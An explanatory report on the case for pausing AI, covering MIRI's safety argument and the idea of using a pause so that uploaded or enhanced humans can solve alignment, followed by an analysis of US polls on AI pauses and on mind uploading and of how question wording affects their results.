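# Two reasons for pausing AI, safety and time for mind uploading, and how the public responds to each

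## The two arguments for a pause

An AI pause is a temporary or indefinite halt to developing artificial intelligence systems above some level of capability. One of the main groups calling for a pause is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2023, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model), enforced by international agreement. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) also described a fallback for governments unwilling to go that far. They would build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later if they decide they must.

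Campaigners want a pause mainly because they think AI is dangerous. Some, including Yudkowsky, also think people should use the time to make humans smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers (uploading), and let the smarter humans solve the safety problem. The safety rationale is that AI development should pause because building AI now risks serious harm or human extinction. The upload rationale is that it should pause to give uploaded humans time to arrive first.

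### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that at least matches humans at these tasks, but many writers in this field use the two terms interchangeably.

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, from the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, defines it more broadly as ensuring that what advanced AI does fits with humans' interests. A system that pursued its makers' aims would meet the first definition but not the second if those aims were bad for everyone else. The narrower definition is enough for the dispute over a pause, because MIRI holds that nobody yet knows how to achieve even that kind of alignment for a system smarter than its makers.

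Mind uploading means copying a particular person's mind from the brain into a computer, where the copy, called an upload, runs. The technical route is whole brain emulation, which involves scanning a brain and then simulating it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Anna Salamon, in the MIRI talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, described a copy so exact that it has the original's behaviour, goals and voice inside a simulated world. This describes what the copy does but leaves open whether it is conscious and whether it is the same person.

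Nobody can emulate a human brain today. Salamon listed three things emulation requires: computer hardware, brain imaging, and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, the scanning and the neuroscience do not yet exist, and the computing power may not either. The same page gives a median estimate of 2064 for emulation's arrival, from Anders Sandberg, a researcher who co-wrote a technical roadmap for emulation. This is one person's rough forecast, but it gives a sense of how long a pause meant to allow time for uploading might have to last.

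The gains Salamon described come from what computers allow after the upload, since a faithful copy of an average researcher is still an average researcher. Operators could run the copy faster than a biological brain, duplicate it, save it when it was most productive and restart it from there, or try small variations and keep whichever worked. Speed alone could matter a great deal. If a project had a four-year lead over its rivals and ran its uploads at a thousand times human speed, those uploads would have four thousand years of working time to design safety measures.

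Human enhancement is the wider category, covering any use of technology, biological or digital, to raise human abilities beyond the normal range. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. A transhumanist may want uploading for its own sake, as a way around death, but the upload rationale doesn't depend on that. Somebody could find transhumanism distasteful and still conclude that uploads are the least bad way of getting researchers who can make AI safe.

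### The safety rationale

MIRI did not start out as a campaign against AI. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided the assumption was false, and the organisation moved to alignment research. By MIRI's own account that effort failed to prevent the present emergency, and the only reasonable response left is to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

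1. Companies are making AI systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to understand or control them.
2. If this continues, someone will build a superintelligence without knowing how to set its aims.
3. Losing control of such a system could be irreversible, up to and including human extinction, so there may be no second attempt.
4. Development should therefore stop until people know how to continue safely.

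The claim about understanding rests on how engineers make modern AI. According to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, early researchers wanted a working theory of cognition, but engineers today mostly build enormous networks and train them on enormous amounts of data. Few are trying to understand minds at all. Such a system can improve a great deal without its builders knowing why it does what it does.

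This differs from ordinary worries about new technology because the harm would be irreversible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. On the book's companion site, *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares today's AI researchers with alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves about how much they knew. Humanity could survive this because one alchemist's mistake could not wipe it out. Scientists normally correct their mistakes by failing and trying again, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first serious failure with superintelligence could leave no chance to try again.

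The book's central claim is that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Reviewers have disputed the premises. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats key parts of the case as open. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is harsher, calling the argument a "daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises. But a person can support a pause without being as confident of disaster as MIRI is, because even a fairly small chance of a total and permanent loss may justify waiting. Poll respondents who support a pause may not think doom is the most likely result, or have extinction in mind at all.

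Stopping "until it is safe" also implies starting again. In a footnote to its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that it wants humanity to build them after learning how to do so safely. The safety rationale leaves open how humanity would learn this.

### The upload rationale

The upload rationale is one answer, and it too goes in steps:

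1. A pause needs an end, or at least a plan for what happens while it lasts.
2. Present-day humans may be unable to solve alignment, even with extra time.
3. Considerably smarter humans might be able to.
4. Uploading is one way to get considerably smarter humans.
5. AI development should therefore wait until uploaded humans exist and have had time to work on the problem.

MIRI's wording already implies that a halt needs an end. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expressed hope that governments would agree to a lengthy halt on frontier AI, lasting until humanity had found "some realistic path forward". A halt may also be fragile. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) reports Yudkowsky's view that human intelligence amplification (HIA) is a way out, perhaps the main one, once people have "unstably delayed" AGI. If the delay could break down at any time, it makes sense to want something useful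 to happen during it.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present-day humans can solve alignment, partly because researchers can't reliably tell whether a solution is right. They don't consider the problem unsolvable, but on their site they argue that people are nowhere near solving it and that, at the current level of human ability, a researcher's belief in having a solution is poor evidence of having one. Decades more work could just produce more confident mistakes. Many in the field hope to hand the problem to AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve it would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could verify its answer.

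The remaining option is smarter humans, who according to If Anyone Builds It are "pre-aligned" because they share other people's basic motives. The book suggests that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein might be able to notice their own rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. It calls the prospect very uncertain but worth far more investment than it gets. tsvibt offers a shorter argument for enhancement in general. Making humanity less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. The first premise is questionable, because a less intelligent humanity might also be further from building superintelligence, and a more intelligent one might get there sooner. The effect of enhancement on the risk depends on whether the extra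 ability goes into safety or into the race, which is why the argument for it is paired with a pause.

A contributor to the forum LessWrong argues in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* that whole brain emulation, or uploading, is the form of enhancement most likely to work. This depends on people holding off from building superintelligence once they can, and using the extra time to finish the emulation. The contributor dismisses genetics as too slow and doubts that a person with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with the equivalent of 2,000. The post also argues that brain implants good enough to help would already contain the technology for superintelligence. Salamon made a different, more guarded case that uploads would be a relatively known quantity, with human values, so people could design much of the safety machinery before the technology exists.

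She did not think uploading would be a stable end point, because simulated humans could also design AGI, and do it faster. Whoever controls the hardware could reset uploaded minds to hold them to chosen goals, and a group of copies of one person might take over through economic means or hacking. She concluded that emulation probably improves the odds of a good outcome, and she was least certain about whether anyone could make it arrive before AGI.

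Research towards uploading may also speed up ordinary AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts three pathways to human-level AI: de novo AGI (new designs), neuromorphic AGI (designs that borrow from the brain) and whole brain emulation. Salamon noted that work on hardware, imaging and neuroscience contributes to brain-like AI as well as emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all of the problems in emulation would be great, but solving 5 to 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, because it is much easier to extract some useful capability from the brain than to copy a whole person. If that is right, the halt on AI has to come before the push for uploads. *If Anyone Builds It* argues for the same order for enhancement generally, because augmented researchers would need years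 or decades and could not win a race against companies building unaligned systems.

### What MIRI put in writing

The clearest documentary source for the upload rationale is a footnote in MIRI's January 2024 update. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote the update, which sets out three objectives: to secure an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to continue funding some research. In the footnote, which concerns the research objective, MIRI reports that Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability and "should instead pursue human cognitive enhancement (e.g., via uploading)", after which smarter "(trans)humans" would work out alignment.

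This is limited evidence for several reasons. The view belongs to two named people, and according to the same footnote, staff differ in how hopeful they are about research. Uploading is mentioned as an example of enhancement. The passage is about who should do alignment research, whereas the body of the update gives the risk of extinction as the reason for the halt.

A neighbouring footnote is attached to the proposal for a halt. In it, MIRI observes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. It then describes an alternative from Soares, in which researchers could give up on de novo AGI and pursue whole brain emulation or cognitive enhancement, where the risks are far lower and success is easier to recognise. Emulation would then be a substitute for aligned AGI that could deliver many of the same near-term benefits. This differs slightly from building uploads to solve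 alignment, though both ideas offer something to wait for during a halt.

By 2025 the emphasis had moved to biology. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, covers embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces, but does not mention uploading. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several things humanity might do after a shutdown. Two of MIRI's leaders want enhanced humans to solve alignment, and in 2024 MIRI gave uploading as an example of how to get them, but it would be wrong to describe uploading as the hidden purpose of MIRI's campaign.

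### How the arguments fit together, and what to ask the public

The upload rationale depends on the safety rationale, because if building AI now were not dangerous, there would be no reason to make it wait for uploads, and one could develop both. It also gives a purpose for the time gained. The safety rationale does not depend on uploading. A person can want AI stopped and have no interest in uploading, or think it abhorrent, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they can "shake hands" with people who reject enhancement but support a shutdown.

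The two pauses may still differ in practice. A pause that ends when experts agree on a safe method could be short if they make quick progress. A pause that waits for mind uploading would last at least as long as the neuroscience takes, and it would end in a world with digital people. Someone could reasonably agree that AI is dangerous and still prefer the first kind, so people who support a pause for safety won't necessarily support one for uploading.

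Three questions about public opinion are easy to confuse: whether people support a pause, whether they approve of uploading, and whether hearing that uploading is the purpose of a pause changes their support for it. Polls can measure the first two, but comparing those results can't show how people respond when a campaigner presents uploading as the reason to pause.

If, hypothetically, 60 per cent of people supported a pause and 30 per cent approved of uploading, the share who held both views could be anything from zero to 30 per cent. Even the exact overlap would not show how the uploading argument would affect support for a pause. Some people who dislike uploading may still back the pause because they fear AI, while others may stop backing it when they learn it is meant to allow time for uploading. Opponents of the pause who like the idea of uploading might come to support it.

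Testing whether the reason given for a pause changes public support for it requires an experiment. Researchers would randomly assign people to read different reasons for the same pause, then ask everyone the same question about whether they support it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read anything, so a difference in support larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the reasons. Because the argument for uploading also includes the danger from AI, the useful comparison is between people who read the safety argument alone and people who read the same argument with uploading added as the purpose of the pause. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

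## Opinion polls on pausing AI for safety

In American polls from 2025 and 2026, support for an AI pause mostly ranges from 48 to 68 per cent, but in one survey only 21 per cent chose a ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Most of the questions state or imply that the reason for pausing is safety, so the results measure support for a pause on those grounds.

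### The main results

Pollsters began asking about a pause in spring 2023, after the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for one. YouGov asked about it in three wordings and found 58 to 61 per cent in favour. For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a study by the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 adults a similar question that April. They estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it, 20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent didn't know.

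Two polls from 2025 found more support than that. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults that the polling company ran on its own account from 30 July to 4 August. Respondents read that some experts had suggested halting work for a time on AI able to do better than people at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight then asked whether they supported or opposed the idea. About 67 per cent were in favour (36 per cent strongly and 31 per cent somewhat), 16 per cent were opposed and 17 per cent were not sure.

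The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. According to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until the technology is proven safe, while 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents could back several approaches, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both, and many of them may not see much difference between pausing and going slowly. On a separate question about superhuman AI, the same share, 64 per cent, thought either that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

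The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through online opt-in panels. Most questions asked respondents to choose between two policies or say they were not sure. One policy was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe (AIPI, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21.

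Several polls appeared in September 2026, as AI researchers warned publicly about extinction and heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the week before. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, paraphrases it as a plan to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently. Of the voters polled, 68 per cent supported the proposal and 25 per cent opposed it.

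Days later, Politico and the research firm Public First found much less support for a pause in an online survey of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September. As The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) paraphrases the options, 48 per cent thought "we should pause AI development to mitigate risks", 31 per cent thought development should continue, and 22 per cent didn't know. About 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so some people who saw that risk didn't choose a pause.

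Other polls that month asked about the speed of AI development. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most wanted development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent described the present pace as "too fast", 27 per cent as "about right" and 8 per cent as "too slow". Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing AI down would be good or bad. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55 per cent said good, 13 per cent said bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

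At the end of September the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and that 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

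Support for a pause was 51 per cent in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll and 48 per cent in Politico's 2026 poll, but the two polls used different questions, answer options and samples, so these results don't form a trend.

### Two wordings compared

In March 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people a question that differs from Verasight's in almost every phrase. The firm asked "How do you feel about the current pace" at which AI is advancing, and 57 per cent chose "too fast", 26 per cent "the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", while 15 per cent were not sure.

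- **Who is behind the idea.** Verasight opened with "Some experts have proposed". Respondents learned that informed people favour a pause and heard nothing about experts who don't. Blue Rose mentioned nobody.
- **What people are judging.** "A temporary pause" is a policy, and the word "temporary" promises that development will start again. "How do you feel about the current pace" asks for a feeling, and someone can find the pace too fast without wanting the government to do anything about it.
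- **Which AI.** Verasight limited the pause to systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks". Respondents who like the chatbot they already use could agree without giving it up. Blue Rose asked about artificial intelligence as a whole, so an answer could just as well be about homework, job cuts or fake videos.
- **When it ends.** "Until stronger regulations are in place" sets an end and also implies a reason, since it suggests that present rules are too weak. A respondent who mainly wants regulation could support the pause as a way of getting it. Blue Rose's question has no end and no reason.
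- **The possible answers.** Verasight's respondents could favour the idea, oppose it or say they weren't sure. Blue Rose also let people say that things are fine as they are.

Most of these features probably raised support for the pause in Verasight's poll, but comparing two polls cannot show how much each one contributed. The surveys took place more than seven months apart and used different panels.

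### Why support varies so much

AIPI's survey gives better evidence because it compared the same ban with two alternatives. Support for the ban was 42 points lower against mandatory standards than against no regulation. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other without being inconsistent. AIPI itself interprets the 63 per cent support for a ban over no regulation as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition. Its questions on data centres showed the same pattern. Support for a local ban dropped from 57 to 38 per cent once voters could choose data centres with AI safeguards.

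When pollsters ask whether people support or oppose a pause, the supporters include everyone who finds one acceptable. If respondents must instead choose between policies, only those who prefer a pause to the alternative offered are counted. Both results are valid, but a campaigner who cites the first as evidence that most people want a pause more than anything else overstates the result.

Question format affects support even when the proposals are similar. In the same AIPI survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8 per cent disagreed. In practice, this proposal is close to the ban that 21 per cent chose when the alternative was standards. It covers a narrower class of systems, and people answering agree-or-disagree questions tend to agree with the statement, but the bigger difference is probably that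 this question offered no competing policy.

Politico's 48 per cent support for a pause looks low partly because 22 per cent of respondents didn't know. But the two polls are just as far apart among people who gave an opinion, with about 61 per cent backing the pause in Politico's poll and about 80 per cent in Verasight's. Politico's respondents could choose to let development continue, and 31 per cent did, almost twice the share who opposed Verasight's pause. People may find it easier to say that AI development should continue than to oppose something experts have proposed. Politico's question also seems to have covered AI development in general, while Verasight's covered only systems that outperform humans.

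For questions about speed, by contrast, the option of being unsure explains nearly all of the difference between the polls. AP-NORC's 64 per cent for "too fast" is seven points above Blue Rose's figure, but AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 per cent, which leaves almost no room for unsure respondents. Excluding Blue Rose's unsure respondents raises its figure to 67 per cent.

Fewer people choose the strictest option when a poll also offers a middle one. CBS News offered slowing down as well as stopping, and most people chose slowing down. In FLI's 2025 survey on superhuman AI, which Bryson Gillette carried out, respondents could choose to wait until the technology was safe, and 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it. A year later the same firm asked registered voters whether they supported or opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 58 per cent were opposed. Opinion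 may have hardened over that year, but some of the 58 per cent would presumably have chosen "not until it is safe" if the poll had offered it.

The stated condition for ending a pause seems to matter less than one might expect. Congress could meet Verasight's condition by passing a law, while FLI's required proof of safety, which could take decades or never come. Support was nonetheless similar, at 67 per cent in one poll and 64 in the other. Respondents may not have considered how long either pause would last, or other differences between the polls may have offset the effect of the condition. None of the published wordings gives a length in years, and support might fall if a question specified a long wait.

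#### A bill and its contents

People may support a one-sentence summary of a bill without supporting the bill itself. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced a proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause until a federal regulator has written safety rules, and a push for international agreements. Data for Progress polled people on the proposal before its sponsors introduced the bill in Congress on 23 September.

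The bill is much more specific. It would impose a pause on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and set prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026). The government could also dissolve a company that broke the law and seize its assets, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026).

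The 68 per cent in the Data for Progress poll is therefore weak evidence of how many people support these details. The question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so respondents who liked only one had to accept or reject both. Landes similarly objects to treating the pause, the regulator and the ban as a single demand.

#### China and the benefits of AI

Large majorities in two polls favoured careful AI development over staying ahead of other countries. The questions addressed a common argument against a pause, that it would hand the lead to China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 8 in 10 favoured careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and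 responsibly, while 23 per cent put staying ahead of the rest of the world first.

But neither question is about a pause. The United States can pursue "careful" and "responsible" development while China continues its own, and a respondent could reasonably want both care and a lead. Asking whether the United States should halt even if China doesn't would be a harder test. When AIPI asked about coordinating with allies on standards, the result was only 55 per cent to 26, well below its figures for domestic controls.

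The same problem affects polls that mention slower progress as a drawback. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress is slower. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025) cites a Gallup finding that 80 per cent want the government to put AI safety first even if development slows. Both figures are higher than any figure for a pause, as one would expect if people accept a slowdown more readily than a stop.

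Mentioning benefits does not seem to destroy support for a pause either. In the FLI survey, reported in full in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read about what advanced AI might do and were told that supporters expect great benefits while critics warn of severe risks. They then rated reasons on both sides. Two-thirds thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and nearly two-thirds still supported an immediate pause. The least popular of six benefits was "Expanding human capabilities and consciousness", which 53 per cent called a good reason and 23 per cent a bad one. This is the closest item in these polls to human enhancement, but it concerns enhancement by means of superhuman AI, whereas the upload rationale involves delaying superhuman AI.

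People can support a pause without objecting to AI in principle. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and about 36 per cent agreed that, given the benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it.

#### Who asked, and how

FLI has called for a pause since 2023, and its survey asked respondents to rate half a dozen dangers from AI, including human extinction. If the interviews followed the order of the report, respondents did this before answering the question about a pause, which may have made them more likely to support one. Data for Progress tested a proposal from politicians on its own side. Elsey and Moss worried about this kind of influence in 2023. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed the open letter,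 but Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" had signed and added a short statement of the opposing view. They suggested that this more neutral framing might explain their lower figure. However, one of YouGov's versions had also included an opposing statement and still found 60 per cent support, so the neutral answer option that a fifth of Elsey and Moss's respondents chose may have mattered more.

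Polls for sponsors with a stake in the issue do not always produce high figures. Verasight had no obvious stake in a pause, and its 67 per cent is within a point of the Data for Progress result. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician and prominent target of the AI industry. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast, a lower share than AP-NORC found in the same month.

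### Where the safety reason comes in

The poll questions about a pause all include a safety rationale, either as an explicit reason for pausing or as part of the condition for resuming. The questions that give no reason are about something else, usually the speed of AI.

| Poll | Safety reason in the question, as published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Stated: pause until the technology is proven safe | 64% support |
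| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Stated: ban until research proves the systems safe | 63% choose it over no regulation, 21% over standards |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | Stated: pause to mitigate risks | 48% choose it |
| Verasight, 2025 | Implied: pause until there are stronger regulations | 67% support |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Implied: the proposal would pause AI until a regulator sets safety rules | 68% support |
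| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, September 2026 | None | 58% oppose building superintelligent AI |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | None | 64% say "too fast" |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times, September 2026 | None | 55% say slowing down would be good |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | None | 57% say "too fast" |

None of these polls included a question about a pause with no reason given, so they do not measure how much the safety reason adds to support. Support might be about the same without it, because people bring their own reasons, or it might be much lower. The figure of 67 per cent for a pause until there are stronger regulations cannot be assumed to apply to a pause "until uploaded humans can solve the safety problem", because both the reason and the end condition would be different.

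Many respondents in September 2026 would have connected slowing down AI with danger even if the question gave no reason for it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and for stronger safety standards.

People who see AI as dangerous often have different dangers in mind than MIRI does. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent saw a high risk of the loss of many jobs, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People worried about jobs may well support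 a pause for safety, but they have less reason to care whether smarter humans use the time to solve alignment.

### Who the supporters are

Support for a pause crosses party lines, though the size of the partisan gap depends on the question. Data for Progress found that 72 per cent of Democrats, 70 per cent of independents and third-party voters, and 63 per cent of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar proposal. Politico's poll grouped people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election. Among those on the left, 58 per cent wanted a pause and 28 per cent wanted development to continue. Those on the right were more evenly split, at 44 per cent to 40.

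In AIPI's polling, 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. The parties differed more on speed, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans telling AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. President Trump had by then come out against slowing down, which may have made speed a more partisan question than control. In 2023, Elsey and Moss found no difference by party in support for a pause.

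In Politico's figures, only 16 per cent of the right and 13 per cent of the left didn't know what they wanted, compared with 22 per cent of everyone. Undecided people must therefore be much more common among those who voted for neither side or didn't vote. Polls of likely voters leave many of them out, which could be one reason Data for Progress found fewer people without an opinion.

Women are consistently more cautious about AI than men. In 2023 about one and a half times as many men as women opposed a pause. AIPI found in 2026 that 65 per cent of women and 47 per cent of men were more concerned than excited about AI. In the FLI survey, men made up 66 per cent of the small group who were content for superhuman AI to go ahead under present conditions.

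The effect of age has become less clear. The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause in 2023, and in AIPI's survey concern rose from 41 per cent among voters under 35 to 73 per cent among those aged 65 and over. But AP-NORC found more concern about AI's speed among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and above. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI during the year. These results may differ from AIPI's because its sample of likely voters missed many of the young people who are becoming more negative about AI. Alternatively, younger people may dislike what AI does to society without feeling more worried than excited. None of the 2026 polls establishes whether the young or the old are now more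 supportive of a pause.

Bryson Gillette tested FLI's respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, compared with 49 per cent of those with low scores. Yet an immediate pause was the second most popular policy among low scorers, people who had never used AI tools, and households with incomes under $50,000, while high scorers and college graduates preferred several forms of regulation to it. Better-informed people seem to be more worried about AI but also more inclined to trust a regulator to deal with it.

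Few of these supporters, whatever their background, treat AI as a priority. It came last of 13 issues in the poll for Bores's organisation. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Elsey and Moss warned in 2023 that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may pick up "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot because they were asked. Such opinions could shift quickly when people hear a new argument for or against a pause.

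## What the public thinks of mind uploading

Most Americans appear to oppose mind uploading. The Sentience Institute, which researches attitudes to digital minds, reported in a blog post that 59 per cent of US adults were against it in 2023. In the same survey, 63 per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans. A majority therefore supported something close to a pause for safety, but a majority also opposed the technology that a pause for mind uploading would allow time to develop. It is harder to tell how much the two majorities overlap.

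### One survey with both questions

Both figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the institute has run since 2021. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) describe the one-time supplement that contained both questions. They surveyed 1,099 US adults, recruited through several online panels, from May to July 2023, and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) combines the supplement with two other AIMS waves, for a total of 3,500 respondents. It reports 62.9 per cent support for the ban, with a margin of error of about three points.

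For the item on the ban, people could agree or disagree with the statement "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans." The ban has no stated reason or end, which makes it stricter than most of the pauses other pollsters have asked about.

Pauketat and colleagues asked about uploading twice. They first presented two views and had respondents place themselves on a scale between them. One view was that uploading would be very good, because uploaded humans could use fewer resources, live longer without biological disease, and have "enhanced intelligence and a greater ability to improve the world". The opposing view was that uploading would mean "we are no longer truly human", change how people want to live, and distract them from improving the real world. They also asked, without giving arguments, whether respondents agreed or disagreed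 with a statement supporting people one day using technology to "upload their minds into computers".

The institute's blog post does not specify which question produced the 59 per cent. If it was the first, most respondents opposed uploading even after reading that it could make humans smarter and better at improving the world, which is part of the case for enhancement. If it was the second, they were reacting to the idea without having read any arguments.

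For statements like the second one, Pauketat and colleagues calculated agreement only among people who had an opinion. If they calculated the uploading figure the same way, up to 41 per cent of those with an opinion were in favour. That is a large minority for a technology that doesn't exist and that many respondents had probably never thought about.

#### The habit of agreeing

This survey illustrates people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Respondents saw one statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development and another opposing it. According to the Sentience Institute, 71 per cent agreed with the first and 37 per cent with the second. These figures add up to 108 per cent, so roughly 8 per cent or more must have agreed with both.

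The habit of agreeing with survey statements inflates support for the ban, because supporters had to agree. If the 59 per cent comes from the bare statement on uploading, the same habit lowers that figure, because opponents had to disagree. Real opposition to uploading could then be somewhat higher than 59 per cent, and real support for the ban somewhat lower than 63 per cent. The four-point gap is too small to show which opinion is more common.

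The surrounding questions can also affect people's answers. The institute's main AIMS survey, also run in 2023, was mostly about the moral treatment of sentient AI, while the supplement focused on risk and safety. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 62 per cent in the main survey and 70 per cent in the supplement. The samples were different, but the supplement's questions about danger may well have made people more cautious about AI in general, and could have made them more cautious about uploading too.

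#### Uploads under the survey's definition of AI

Respondents also read a definition of "robots/AIs" at the start of the supplement. It covered intelligent entities built by humans, such as "virtual copies of human brains", so an uploaded person would count as an AI.

This complicates the results on bans. Taken literally, the global ban on developing sentience in robots or AIs, which 70 per cent supported, would cover any upload that can feel. Respondents who wanted to ban artificial general intelligence smarter than humans might have included enhanced uploads in that, although the survey didn't define the term. Few respondents will have followed the definition so closely, and most were probably thinking of machines. But anyone who wants a ban on superhuman minds in computers to exempt uploads can't assume that the 63 per cent already accept that exemption.

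People were even less keen on other ways of combining humans with machines. In the supplement, 71 per cent supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and 72 per cent a global ban on "robot-human hybrids". The survey did not define either term. The Sentience Institute presumes that respondents were thinking of futuristic cases, not hearing aids or artificial limbs, and suggests that uploads might count as a kind of AI-enhanced human. Its possible explanations for the opposition, which the survey did not test, include a wish to protect what seems distinctively human, a general preference for the status quo, and a fear of contamination.

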